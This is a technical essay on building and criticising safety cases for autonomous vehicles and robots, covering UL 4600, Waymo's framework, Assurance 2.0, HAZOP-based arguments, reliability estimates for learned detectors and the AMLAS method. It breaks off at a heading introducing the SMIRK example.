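Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American safety standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 as a standard for evaluating autonomous products. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're standardizing the safety case." UL 4600 lists topics that a safety case must address, including risk analysis, testing, data integrity and interaction with people, whereas a conventional product standard might set a maximum braking distance.

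UL 4600 does not require a particular technology, set pass/fail criteria for safety, or fix an acceptable level of risk. The shuttle's developer could choose between cameras and lidar but would have to explain how it had validated the detector. It would also have to propose and defend its own limit on risk. Two companies could therefore both conform to the standard while accepting different rates of fatal crashes.

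UL 4600 contains long lists of prompts to remind writers of matters they may have overlooked, much as guide words do in HAZOP. Most of the prompts in the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), were for light road vehicles. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) reports that the third edition added driverless trucks. The scope published by ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" and states that design teams are expected to add their own prompts. A developer who answers only the listed prompts could miss a hazard specific to its vehicle.

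Wagner and Carlan's framework is one way to build a case that conforms to UL 4600. They work at Edge Case Research, where Koopman was chief technology officer when the standard appeared. Their top claim is that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough to operate in its operating domain. Separate branches of the argument cover the organisation and its safety culture, the design and testing of the vehicle, and how the developer deals with hazards discovered in operation.

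The framework takes this broad approach because a developer cannot collect enough crash data before launch to show that its vehicles are safer than human drivers. The safety case therefore has to rely partly on evidence about engineering and safety culture. This evidence is relevant because a careful organisation is more likely to find and correct faults, but it does not show how often the vehicles will crash.

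### Waymo's framework and its audit

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) describes how Waymo prepares the safety case for its driverless taxi service. The case covers the driving system and the rest of the service, including remote assistance and roadside support. Its top goal is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a definition of safety that also appears in automotive standards.

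Waymo evaluates its service with several methods and sets an acceptance criterion for each. It argues that each criterion is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that Waymo meets it. Waymo also assesses whether the criteria together are enough to support the top goal.

One of Waymo's methods tests how well its vehicles avoid collisions. To pass, the system must perform at least comparably to a computer model of an attentive human driver, across groups of scenarios and types of road user. The test covers conflicts that another road user starts, but not those that Waymo's vehicle starts. It also provides weaker evidence about the most severe crashes, so Waymo has to rely on other methods for those parts of the argument.

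The writers set out each argument in a plain-language table instead of a GSN diagram. Besides the context, argument and evidence, the table has columns for limitations and counter-arguments. In the counter-argument column, the writers must name alternatives and explain why they rejected them. For the collision test, they might explain why they compared the vehicles with an attentive driver rather than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted.

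Safety specialists who did not develop the evaluation methods write the case. The people responsible for each method check that the case describes it correctly, and another reviewer inside the company looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues call their publication "a methods paper, not a results paper". Outsiders can use it to examine how Waymo argues for safety, but not to judge whether the evidence in the case is strong enough.

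In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policy documents on how staff create claims, identify evidence and manage the process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies consistently. According to Waymo, the programme followed all of an industry consortium's best-practice guidance for assessing safety cases and met the requirements of ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases.

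The audit is useful evidence that Waymo follows an orderly process, although the account of it comes from Waymo. As described, the audit covered the process for preparing and assessing the safety case. A company could pass such an audit and still set an acceptance criterion too low, because the auditors would check whether staff justified the criterion according to policy, not whether the justification is right.

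### Confirmation bias and paperwork

Leveson, who developed STPA, has criticised safety cases since at least 2011. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend towards confirmation bias, looking for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlooking evidence against it. Favarò and colleagues report her later criticism that writers may assemble a case after the work is finished and include only favourable results. She also argued that GSN can encourage bias by arranging claims as separate branches of a tree.

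The shuttle's argument has this weakness. Its detection and braking goals each have their own branch and tests, so a reviewer could accept both without asking whether glare from a wet road also shortens the detection distance.

The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod is a well-known example of a failed safety case. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that those who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and had treated the case largely as paperwork. Loba and colleagues cite the review when they warn against collecting evidence first and then fitting the argument to it.

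Bias and paperwork are separate problems, and trying to fix one can make the other worse. A company might respond to the Nimrod findings by requiring more forms, reviews and signatures, but if the people completing them still assume that the system is safe, they will produce a longer document with the same omissions.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, an extension of CAE that encourages writers to look for reasons why their argument might be wrong. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes its main features, including defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim or the step leading to it. The writers must answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

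For the shuttle, one defeater is that the testers made all 98 approaches on a dry road. They could answer it by repeating the tests on a wet road. If the detection distance fell to 4 m, the shuttle could not stop in time from 15 km/h. The engineers might then improve the shuttle as well as the argument by lowering the speed limit to 10 km/h, which would shorten the wet-road stopping distance to about 2.7 m.

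Assurance 2.0 also limits writers to five types of argument, so that reviewers can see what each step does:

- concretion, which makes a general claim specific, as when "acceptably safe" becomes a maximum collision rate
- substitution, which replaces one claim with another, as when a claim about a test shuttle stands in for a claim about the shuttles in service
- decomposition, which divides a claim into parts, such as one for each hazard
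- calculation, such as the comparison of 7 m with 5.0 m
- evidence incorporation, which connects a claim to a test result or other evidence

The writers can support a step with a side claim, which states why the step is justified. For the substitution above, the side claim might be that both shuttles have the same camera, brakes and software. If the hospital later installs a new camera, reviewers can see which step to reconsider.

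Chen and colleagues found that Assurance 2.0 lacked a standard way to ensure that a case covered everything relevant, so they created a template for driverless vehicles. One co-author was from Wayve, which develops end-to-end driving models. The template's argument replaces the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements. A side claim is that the requirements are complete and correct.

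The template divides the work into requirements (five stages), verification and validation (six), and operation after launch (four). Writers examine each stage under six headings: people, tools, methods, materials such as datasets, the organisational environment, and measurement. The 15 stages and six headings give 90 claims before writers add any detail about a particular vehicle.

The template would help a developer notice that it had never checked the training of the people who label its images. But the template's categories describe how the company works, not what can happen on the road. A developer could support all 90 claims with good records and still not have considered low sun on a wet road. The side claim that the requirements are complete would then be false, and completeness is particularly hard to prove. Ninety claims also create a lot of paperwork, which Chen and colleagues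 hope to reduce by using spreadsheets and drawing the diagrams automatically.

These methods help a conscientious team find and record its doubts better. They help less when a team wants to finish quickly, because the team can choose defeaters that are easy to answer and decide for itself when an answer is good enough. Chen and colleagues themselves list confirmation bias and the practical handling of defeaters among the remaining limitations of Assurance 2.0.

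Independent reviewers can help if they examine the engineering as well as the records. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a UL 4600 assessor mainly checks that the safety case is complete and traceable, while members of the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The resulting report describes how far the case conforms to the standard without revealing what the case contains, and the developer need not show the technical information to any outside party. Waymo's internal reviewers can examine technical questions in more depth, but they work for the company whose service they are judging.

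The replies therefore answer only part of the criticism, because they make a safety case easier to question but leave most of the technical judgement with the developer. A stronger answer would give outside specialists access to the evidence, time to look for defeaters themselves, and the authority to delay deployment.

### Putting a number on confidence

A GSN diagram does not show how strongly the evidence supports the top goal. Herd and colleagues propose a way to calculate this with subjective logic, a form of probability that separates evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. Each claim receives a belief *b*, a disbelief *d* and an uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. With *r* pieces of evidence for the claim and *s* against it,

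*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*).

The constant *W* determines how quickly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates, and its usual value is 2.

Suppose the shuttle's writers count each successful test as one piece of evidence. For detection, 98 successes and no failures give a belief of 0.98 and an uncertainty of 0.02. For braking, 18 successes give 0.90 and 0.10. The shuttle needs both to work. If each claim had an even chance of being true before the tests, the combined belief is

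*b* = *b*₁*b*₂ + (*b*₁*u*₂ + *u*₁*b*₂)/3 = 0.882 + 0.039 ≈ 0.92.

The writers must also allow for doubt about the step from these two claims to the conclusion, since a person might walk out from behind a van when the shuttle is only 3 m away. Herd and colleagues give each such step in their example a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if its premises are true, and full disbelief if they are false. With the same values, the belief that the shuttle stops in time is 0.92 × 0.95, or about 0.87, and the remaining 0.13 is uncertainty.

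This result depends on several assumptions. The calculation treats the two sets of evidence as independent, although a wet road can affect both detection and braking. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that developers often break this assumption, for example by calculating several measures from the same dataset. The value of 0.95 is also illustrative, not measured.

Counting tests can also lead people to confuse how often a system works with how confident they should be in a safety claim. If the detector had missed the mannequin in 3 of 98 approaches, the formula would give a belief of 0.95. But a claim that it reports every person would be false, and a miss rate of about 3% would probably be unacceptable. The claim has to state the required miss rate, and the evidence has to be assessed against that rate.

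The number also depends on how the writers divide the argument. In Herd and colleagues' example, even perfect evidence gives a belief in the top goal of only 0.86, because each step adds uncertainty. With more realistic evidence, the belief is 0.74, the disbelief 0.05 and the uncertainty 0.21. In a simple chain of ten steps at 0.95 each, perfect evidence would give a belief of about 0.60. Splitting one step into several clearer ones could therefore lower the result even if the vehicle and its tests stayed the same.

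Such numbers are more useful for comparing changes within one argument than for deciding whether a system may operate, but even these comparisons can mislead. For the shuttle, 80 more successful braking tests would raise the final belief from 0.87 to 0.92, while 100 more successful detection tests would raise it only to 0.88. An engineer would probably still choose the detection tests, especially if they varied the people and clothing, because the detector is harder to predict than the brakes. Herd and colleagues allow experts to give opinions in place of counts, which could correct the comparison, but the result would then depend on the experts' judgement. Herd and colleagues also report that few practitioners use numerical methods, mainly because of the extra effort and inadequate guidance.

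## From the hazard worksheet to the safety argument

Many safety arguments go through a list of hazards and show that the developers have dealt with each one. This is enough to make the system safe only if the list is complete. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) includes a GSN example that depends on this premise. Its top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate. One of the goals beneath it is that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated "all identified hazards", which come from an earlier analysis that appears as context. That the identified hazards include all the real ones is an assumption in the diagram, "All hazards have been identified", with nothing to support it.

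Let *L* be the set of hazards on the list and *H* the set that the system really has. Safety depends on the hazards in *H*, but the evidence covers only those in *L*, so the argument assumes that *H* ⊆ *L*, meaning that every real hazard is on the list. The example is meant to explain the notation, so it didn't need to develop this point, but a developer who copied its structure would leave the hardest part of the argument without evidence.

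A completed HAZOP worksheet only partly supports the assumption. It records which combinations of node, parameter and guide word a team considered and what the team found. To conclude that *H* ⊆ *L*, the safety case would also have to show that the nodes covered everything relevant, that the guide words could express every dangerous deviation, that the team recognised the dangers it discussed, and that the design intent was safe.

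The writers can also look for missing hazards by comparing the worksheet with accident records from similar machines, or by asking different people to analyse the system with STPA. No amount of such checking proves that the worksheet is complete, so it is more defensible to claim that the search was adequate for this system and context, and to give the reasons.

### Where each part of the worksheet goes

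A safety case uses more from a HAZOP than the hazard list. The table below follows the "late" row from the delivery robot's worksheet, in which a stop command reaches the motor controller half a second late.

| Worksheet entry | Delivery robot | Place in the safety case | What the writers must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design intent | The controller applies each command immediately | Context | Reasons to think the intent is itself safe |
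| Deviation and consequence | The stop command is late and the robot hits a pedestrian | A goal that the developers have controlled this hazard | The level of risk that counts as acceptable |
| Cause | Many people in view overload the processor | A narrower goal about delays in crowds | Measured delays, and a search for other causes |
| Safeguard | The planner allows a spare 0.5 m | A claim that the safeguard is sufficient | Braking tests |
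| Action | Brake if a command is over 0.2 s old | A derived safety requirement | Reasons for choosing 0.2 s, and tests of the finished software |
| Combinations considered | All the rows, including those without a hazard | Evidence that the search was adequate | Evidence about the team, the diagrams and the guide words |

At 1.5 m/s the robot travels 0.3 m in 0.2 s, so the new limit fits within the planner's spare half metre. The worksheet does not contain that calculation. The software engineer's mark that the action is complete shows that someone changed the software, but the writers of the safety argument still need evidence that the change works.

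### From a misclassified pipeline to a reliability target

For a learned component, the missing evidence is usually a failure rate. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues work from a HAZOP to a safety case for the underwater vehicle on which Qi and colleagues tried HILLS. The vehicle inspects equipment such as oil pipelines and power cables, then docks itself in a cage. The researchers tested it in simulation, with a YOLO vision program that recognises six objects, including a pipe, a gas tank and the docking cage.

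They began with properties a successful mission should have. The vehicle should recognise every asset it has to inspect, avoid collisions, keep a safe distance from assets and dock reliably. They then used HAZOP to look for deviations that could violate these properties. One row of the HAZOP reads as follows.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Flow of data from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning |
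| Parameter and guide word | Data value, wrong value |
| Cause | Misclassification |
| Consequences | Erratic navigation; unsafe distance to assets; collision with assets; failed inspection |
| Mitigations | Acoustic guidance; a minimum classifier reliability for critical objects; the maximum safe distance when the classifier is uncertain |

The minimum reliability is a derived safety requirement without a number, so Dong and colleagues use a fault tree to find one. A HAZOP row is hard to convert directly into a tree because it can list several causes and consequences. So they first write out each route from a cause to a consequence as a chain of events. One chain leads from misclassifying an asset, through three intermediate events, to losing the safe distance. The cause becomes a basic event at the bottom of the tree, and the consequence becomes the top event. Logic gates show whether an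 event occurs only when all the events below it occur or when any one of them does.

Engineers can use the probabilities of the tree's basic events to calculate the probability of the top event. They can also start with a tolerable probability for the top event and work down the tree to find how reliable each component must be.

Suppose the operator will tolerate losing the safe distance once in 10,000 approaches, and the engineers reserve half of this for causes such as thruster failure. Suppose also that a misclassification leads to the hazard only if the acoustic guidance then fails to correct the course, which happens once in 100 times. The misclassification rate can be at most

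0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005,

or one in 200. If cluttered surroundings can confuse both the camera and the acoustic guidance, so that the guidance fails in 5% of the cases where the camera has erred, the limit falls to 0.001.

These numbers are hypothetical because Dong and colleagues do not give a target. They review several principles for setting one, such as the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the underwater vehicle, they favour a comparison with human divers and remote operators, but they note that records of how well people do this work may be lacking and urge the industry to collect them. The chain from HAZOP to safety case therefore has a gap near the top, where someone still has to decide how safe the vehicle must be.

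### Estimating how often the detector is wrong

Dong and colleagues measure reliability as the probability that the classifier gets its next input wrong. They call this λ and define it as

λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*,

where the integral covers every possible input *x*. *I*(*x*) is 1 if the classifier gets *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(*x*) is the operational profile, the probability density of meeting *x* in use. For the vehicle, an input is the image in which an object first comes into view.

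Nobody can check every image, so they divide the inputs into small cells. If Opᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell *i*, and λᵢ is the error rate within that cell, then

λ = ∑ Opᵢλᵢ.

Suppose there are two cells, and a detector misclassifies 0.2% of objects in clear water and 3% in murky water. If a tenth of the sightings are in murky water, λ = 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 0.0048, which meets the limit of 0.005. At a site where three tenths of the sightings are in murky water, the same detector has a λ of 0.0104, which exceeds the limit. A reliability claim therefore needs to include the operating conditions in its context.

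The full method has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into cells so small that every input in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate from a dataset how often inputs fall in each cell.
3. Try random variations within each cell and count the errors. This is a probabilistic version of local robustness, measured against the correct label.
4. Add up the results and calculate an upper bound on λ, equal to the estimate plus 1.96 times its standard deviation for 97.5% confidence.

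Dong and colleagues demonstrate the steps on artificial data, where each input is a point in a square. They use 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells and estimate λ as 0.004891, with a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. These figures are inconsistent, because a variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, which would put the bound at about 0.0088. The published bound follows only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation. If the limit were 0.005, the classifier would pass with the published bound but fail with the higher one, and a reviewer who saw only the final claim would have no reason to check the variance.

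The classifier also got 1.8% of its test points wrong, nearly four times the estimated λ. Dong and colleagues interpret the lower λ as a sign that the model is robust. But if the test points are representative of actual use, their error rate is itself an estimate of λ, so the difference needs an explanation. One possible cause is that the method treats the classifier's most common answer in a cell with no data as correct, so it counts no errors where the classifier is consistently wrong.

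Images need a further shortcut because they would have far too many cells. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, reduces each of the vehicle's 256 × 256 colour images to eight numbers. The researchers estimate the operational profile from these numbers, test small neighbourhoods around a random sample of images, and average the results, weighted by the profile. The next table compares the results with ordinary test errors on two standard datasets, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Adversarial training uses images altered to provoke mistakes.

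| Dataset and training | Error on test images | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On the photographs, the two measures give different rankings of the models. Adversarial training nearly doubles the error on ordinary test images but cuts λ by more than two thirds, because λ also covers artificially varied images. A developer should prefer the adversarially trained model only if those variations resemble what the camera will record in use.

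The very low MNIST figures may partly come from counting frequency twice. If common images make up most of the dataset, a random sample will contain many of them, and weighting the sample by the operational profile then counts their frequency again. Common images also tend to be easy to classify. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that building the sample from existing data can introduce bias.

For the underwater vehicle, a graph of λ shows that adversarial training again improved the result. However, the training also reduced the detector's average precision for the docking cage, a measure of how well it finds and labels the cage, from 0.91 to 0.71 on test images. In a further trial with a real wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, average precision across all signs fell from 0.99 to 0.80, and λ also worsened.

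### Seven assumptions and an argument

The estimate rests on seven assumptions, which Dong and colleagues state openly and discuss one by one.

| Assumption | Their own reservation |
|---|---|
| Inputs with different correct labels are at least some minimum distance apart, and the data are enough to estimate it | The distance is hard to estimate, so developers should keep updating it |
| The dataset represents actual use | Developers often collect equal numbers of each object, whatever its frequency in use |
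| All inputs in a small cell share one correct label | This depends on estimating the minimum distance well |
| The classifier does better than random guessing in every cell | There may be regions where it does worse |
| Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Natural changes, such as lighting, may follow another pattern |
| The estimates for different cells are independent | This is hard to justify and mainly simplifies the mathematics |
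| For images, most of the uncertainty comes from sampling the neighbourhoods | This needs reliable estimates within each neighbourhood and a sample much smaller than the dataset |

The MNIST results do not meet the last condition, because the sample had 70,000 neighbourhoods and the dataset has 70,000 images. The assumption about actual use matters most for the vehicle, whose images came from a simulated pool. Dong and colleagues plan tests in a real tank with waves and changing light.

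In the CAE safety case, each assumption becomes a side claim that the writers must justify for their own system. As in Chen and colleagues' template, the writers restate the top claim as "the vehicle meets all its safety requirements", and they must show that those requirements are well defined, complete and valid. Here they use the HAZOP as evidence that the requirements cover the vehicle's hazards.

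The HAZOP worksheet also affects the argument at a lower level, through the fault tree. The numerical requirements are divided among the components, and a side claim states that the fault tree is good enough to justify the division. For the detector, the claim is that λ is below the required limit at a stated level of confidence, and the four steps of the estimate support it. A missing HAZOP row can therefore damage the case in two ways, by omitting a requirement and by omitting a branch of the fault tree.

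The published argument is a template with undeveloped parts. Object detection has four functions: classifying an object, locating it, detecting it in time and tracking it. Dong and colleagues develop only the claim about classification. The worksheet also applies the guide word "too late" to the flow of data from the detector, and even a perfect λ would not address that deviation.

### Arguing that the hazard analysis is good enough

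Dong and colleagues take their template for requirements from *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report by the consultancy Adelard for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. The report also provides a template for the hazard analysis.

The template separates claims about the inputs to a hazard analysis from claims about its outputs. For the inputs, the writers have to show that the criteria for judging risk are adequate, the process is appropriate, and the people are suitably qualified and experienced. The output claims include that the analysis identifies all relevant scenarios and all potential controls. Separating them is useful because a competent team can follow a good process and still miss something. For the hospital shuttle, a list of attendees and their experience would support an input claim, while a comparison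 with incidents at other hospitals would support an output claim.

The template includes its own table of defeaters. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish a reason to believe that a claim is false from a reason to doubt it. If a nurse points out that staff push beds along the shuttle's route, and no worksheet row mentions beds, the claim that the team identified every relevant scenario is false. If no nurse attended the sessions, the claim may still be true, but the writers have less reason to believe it. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest building a counter-case, an argument that tries to refute the claim. A HAZOP team is well prepared to do this because it has already practised looking for what could go wrong.

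They intend their template to work like a word-processing template, which handles the routine parts and leaves the thinking to the user, rather than like a legal form for a will, which needs only the particulars filled in. A developer who treats it as a form could write "all relevant scenarios identified" in the right box and be no better off than with the bare assumption in the GSN example.

### SACE: hazardous scenarios inside the argument

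The University of York's process for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) makes the search for hazards a required part of the safety case. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe the current version. It has eight stages, covering:

1. the operating context
2. hazardous scenarios
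3. a concept of safe operation
4. safety requirements
5. design
6. hazardous failures
7. operation outside the intended context
8. verification

At the end of each stage, the developers fill in part of a GSN argument. In the top-level argument, one goal is that they have sufficiently mitigated all the hazardous scenarios, and the list of scenarios is its context. A black square beside the list means that the writers must supply a separate argument for trusting it. Yan and colleagues use a GSN example that has only an assumption there.

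According to McDermid and colleagues, many autonomous systems have such complex surroundings that analysts can realistically identify hazards only scenario by scenario. SACE describes a hazardous scenario as a combination of what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. Analysts break each operating scenario into steps and mark the points where the system must make a decision. For each decision, they list the real state of the world, the system's estimate of that state, and the options. The rows below come from Hawkins and colleagues' example of a robot following a planned path.

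| Object in the path? | Does the robot believe so? | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| Yes | Yes | Stop and wait | Possible obstruction |
| Yes | No | Continue at the same speed | Collision |
| No | No | Continue at the same speed | Safe |

In the top row, the robot has detected the object but hits it anyway. A HAZOP limited to perception would miss this hazard because the robot's information is correct. Hawkins and colleagues give a similar example of an insulin pump that correctly registers a rise in blood sugar but keeps the dose the same.

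The first and third rows become one hazardous scenario, in which an object is in the path and the robot keeps going. SACE leaves the robot's belief out of the scenario because a wrong belief is a possible cause of the hazard. Analysts can then look for how the wrong belief could arise, using the modified HAZOP that McDermid and colleagues use for sensing and interpretation. The worksheet therefore supplies causes of the hazard in the scenario.

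Hawkins and colleagues also provide a pattern for arguing that the list of scenarios is adequate. Those who use it claim that they analysed every relevant decision correctly, that they gave adequate attention to interactions with the surroundings, and that validation gives confidence in the result. The evidence for the first two claims is the analysis report, so an analyst who overlooked a decision would produce a report that appears to support both. Validation has to provide the independent check, for example through review by a qualified outsider or simulation of the scenarios.

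How adequate the list is also depends on the earlier description of the operating context. Hawkins and colleagues explain that "wall" is too vague for an office robot, because a lidar may not detect a translucent wall, and that a shuttle among pedestrians needs separate entries for children and adults. They accept that nobody can list every scenario on a city street, but the top claim of their pattern is that the developers have identified "all hazardous scenarios", which is more than the method can establish. One level down they use "sufficiently identified", which would be easier to defend in the top claim.

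SACE assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" already exists and that another process deals with conventional hazards. It covers only work before deployment, and only one autonomous system at a time.

### HAZOP and the safety case, point by point

| Point of comparison | HAZOP | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How could each part depart from its design intent, and what would follow? | Why is the system safe enough for this use in this context? |
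| Inputs | A model of the system, its design intent, guide words and the team's knowledge | A safety criterion, hazard analyses, requirements, test results and operating records |
| Output | A worksheet of deviations, causes, consequences and actions | An argument that connects claims to evidence |
| Burden of proof | The team records a credible deviation without having to prove that it will happen | The developer has to show that the system is safe enough |
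| Completeness | The team works through the chosen combinations | The writers must argue for it or assume it |
| Use of numbers | Few or none, sometimes a rough risk ranking | Limits on risk, measured failure rates and sometimes levels of confidence |
| Audience | Designers, project managers and the safety case writers | Regulators, assessors, operators and the managers who approve release |
| What makes it out of date | A change to the design, its use or its surroundings, or a newly discovered hazard | Any of these, and also a retrained component, new test results or a new safety criterion |

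The difference in the burden of proof affects how people treat doubt. In a HAZOP session, an engineer who is unsure whether a deviation matters can simply have the recorder write it down. In a safety case, the same doubt makes it harder to support a claim that the developer wants to make. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists confirmation bias and poor treatment of uncertainty among the published criticisms of safety cases. A HAZOP team can make a similar mistake by accepting a safeguard too readily, but the procedure at least requires someone to ask what could go wrong.

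The worksheet entry "data value, wrong value" is enough for the engineer who wrote the navigation software, but an official deciding whether the vehicle may work beside a gas pipeline needs to know what the error could cause and why the remaining risk is tolerable. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked makers of infusion pumps to submit safety cases for approval, and its reviewers cannot be expected to reconstruct the argument from worksheets.

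The hazard worksheet and the safety argument can go out of date separately. If engineers retrain the vehicle's detector on new images, the row about misclassification may remain correct while the estimate of λ no longer applies. A report of an unfamiliar accident elsewhere can reveal a missing row even though every test result is still valid. Yan and colleagues point out that developers usually produce formal proofs outside the safety case process, so old results can stay attached to claims about a changed system. They automate the checks for a robot's control software, which helps where engineers can write the requirement and model the software precisely.

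### Following an error through

Suppose a diver is working near the pipeline that the underwater vehicle has come to inspect. Dong and colleagues' collision property requires the vehicle to avoid all obstacles it perceives, and their safe-distance property applies once the vehicle has detected and recognised an asset. Read literally, neither property covers a diver the vehicle never perceives. A HAZOP team that looks only for violations of these properties could therefore overlook the diver. Applying the guide words "no value" to the detector's output could help the team notice the gap, but only if someone thinks of a person in the water.

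If nobody does, the fault tree has no top event for striking a diver. Divers are not among the detector's six categories either, so the estimate of λ does not count errors involving them. The safety case can then use sound tests to show that every requirement is met and every identified hazard is controlled. The vehicle might still avoid the diver by using depth estimates from its stereo camera, but nobody has shown that it will. A reviewer who checks each claim against its evidence will find nothing wrong, because the mistake is an omission. Someone who has worked on such inspections is more likely to find it by asking who else will be in the water.

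Now suppose the team correctly records that the detector could misclassify the docking cage, and requires an error rate of at most 0.005 for critical objects. The cage makes up 2% of first sightings, and the detector gets it wrong 10% of the time. It gets the other objects wrong 0.2% of the time. The overall rate is

λ = 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.002 = 0.00396.

The writers compare this figure with 0.005 and close the worksheet row, although the vehicle will misclassify the cage on one sighting in ten. The hazard is listed and the calculation is correct, but the tests covered a broader set of objects than the worksheet specifies. A reviewer can find this mistake from the documents by comparing the words "for critical objects" with what the testers measured. The remedy is a separate claim for the cage, supported by enough images of it to estimate its error rate.

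## Test evidence for a learned component

Engineers cannot check a trained model line by line against a specification, so a safety case for a learned component has to be based on the data the developers used, how they trained the model and how it performed in tests. The University of York first published a method for building such a safety case, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), in 2021. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is the journal version.

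AMLAS begins after the hazard analysis, and its first GSN pattern includes the assumption that the system's developers have correctly identified the component's safety requirements.

### The six stages of AMLAS

In each stage, the developers produce documents and data, then use them to fill in part of a GSN argument. The six parts together form the safety case for the component.

| Stage | Question | What the developers must produce |
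|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What must the component do for the system to be safe? | Safety requirements for the component in a described system and operating domain |
| 2. Safety requirements | How can they measure this in a model? | Performance and robustness requirements, and a check that these preserve the original intent |
| 3. Data | Which examples does the model need? | Justified data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of how they made them, and validation results |
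| 4. Learning | Is the model suitable, and did they train it properly? | The model, a log of design decisions, and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Does the model work on data that played no part in its development? | Independent verification results and a justification of the data |
| 6. Deployment | Does it still work inside the real system? | A log of assumptions, a check of the hardware and software, and an integration test plan with results |

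Paterson and colleagues use a stop sign detector as their example. In the first stage, they require it to detect any stop sign on the vehicle's path in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 m of the sign. False detections must occur in less than 1% of frames, and the detector must locate real signs to within 1.2 m. Developers could derive such figures from how many signs a careful driver misses per 1,000 miles and how many frames the vehicle records of each sign.

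These limits still allow frequent errors. At ten frames a second, a 1% rate of false signs would average six a minute, so the decision software has to compare several frames before it reacts. A branch that hides a sign in one frame will probably hide it in the next four, so the chance of missing the sign five times in a row is probably higher than it would be if errors in different frames were independent (0.05⁵, or about one in 3 million).

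In the second stage, Paterson and colleagues replace the three requirements with a single one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the detector finds, how often its reports are right and how well it locates the signs. A detector that never reports a false sign but misses 8% of real ones can score 0.92, which meets the new requirement but not the original requirement to find 95% of signs. They therefore expect developers to show that their chosen threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

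The model must also reach this score in different amounts of rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and when signs are damaged or partly hidden. In the example, each of these six features has three or four levels, which makes 1,728 combinations. In the third stage, the developers have to collect images of every combination that can occur. The data should also be relevant, accurately labelled and balanced between types of sign. The images in the example come from Germany, so the developers remove signs that drivers would not see on British roads. They also have too few images of heavy rain, so they add artificial ones.

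Developers usually train many models and choose the one that does best on the internal test data. Part of that model's score may be due to luck, so the fifth stage requires people who did not develop the model to test it on new data. The new data deliberately include many difficult cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light.

The last stage covers changes between the laboratory and the vehicle. For example, the vehicle's computer may need a compressed model with less precise weights, so the developers have to repeat the tests on that computer. They must also explain in the safety argument how they will notice if the system's use no longer matches their assumptions.

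AMLAS specifies what developers must justify, but not how good the evidence has to be. Paterson and colleagues still see defining precise safety metrics and justifying data requirements from a safety perspective as open problems. They designed AMLAS for models that learn from labelled examples before deployment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trying actions and receiving rewards. For these models, the data and learning stages overlap because the reward influences which situations the model explores. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) addresses vision-language-action models, which connect images and language to driving actions.

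ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full international standard, and it supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Developers who follow it must derive safety requirements for the AI system, manage its data, analyse its possible errors, verify and validate it, monitor it in operation, and present an assurance argument. The specification does not set a single acceptable error rate for all uses. Paterson and colleagues list it among the industry guidance that AMLAS has supported.

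### A complete case: SMIRK

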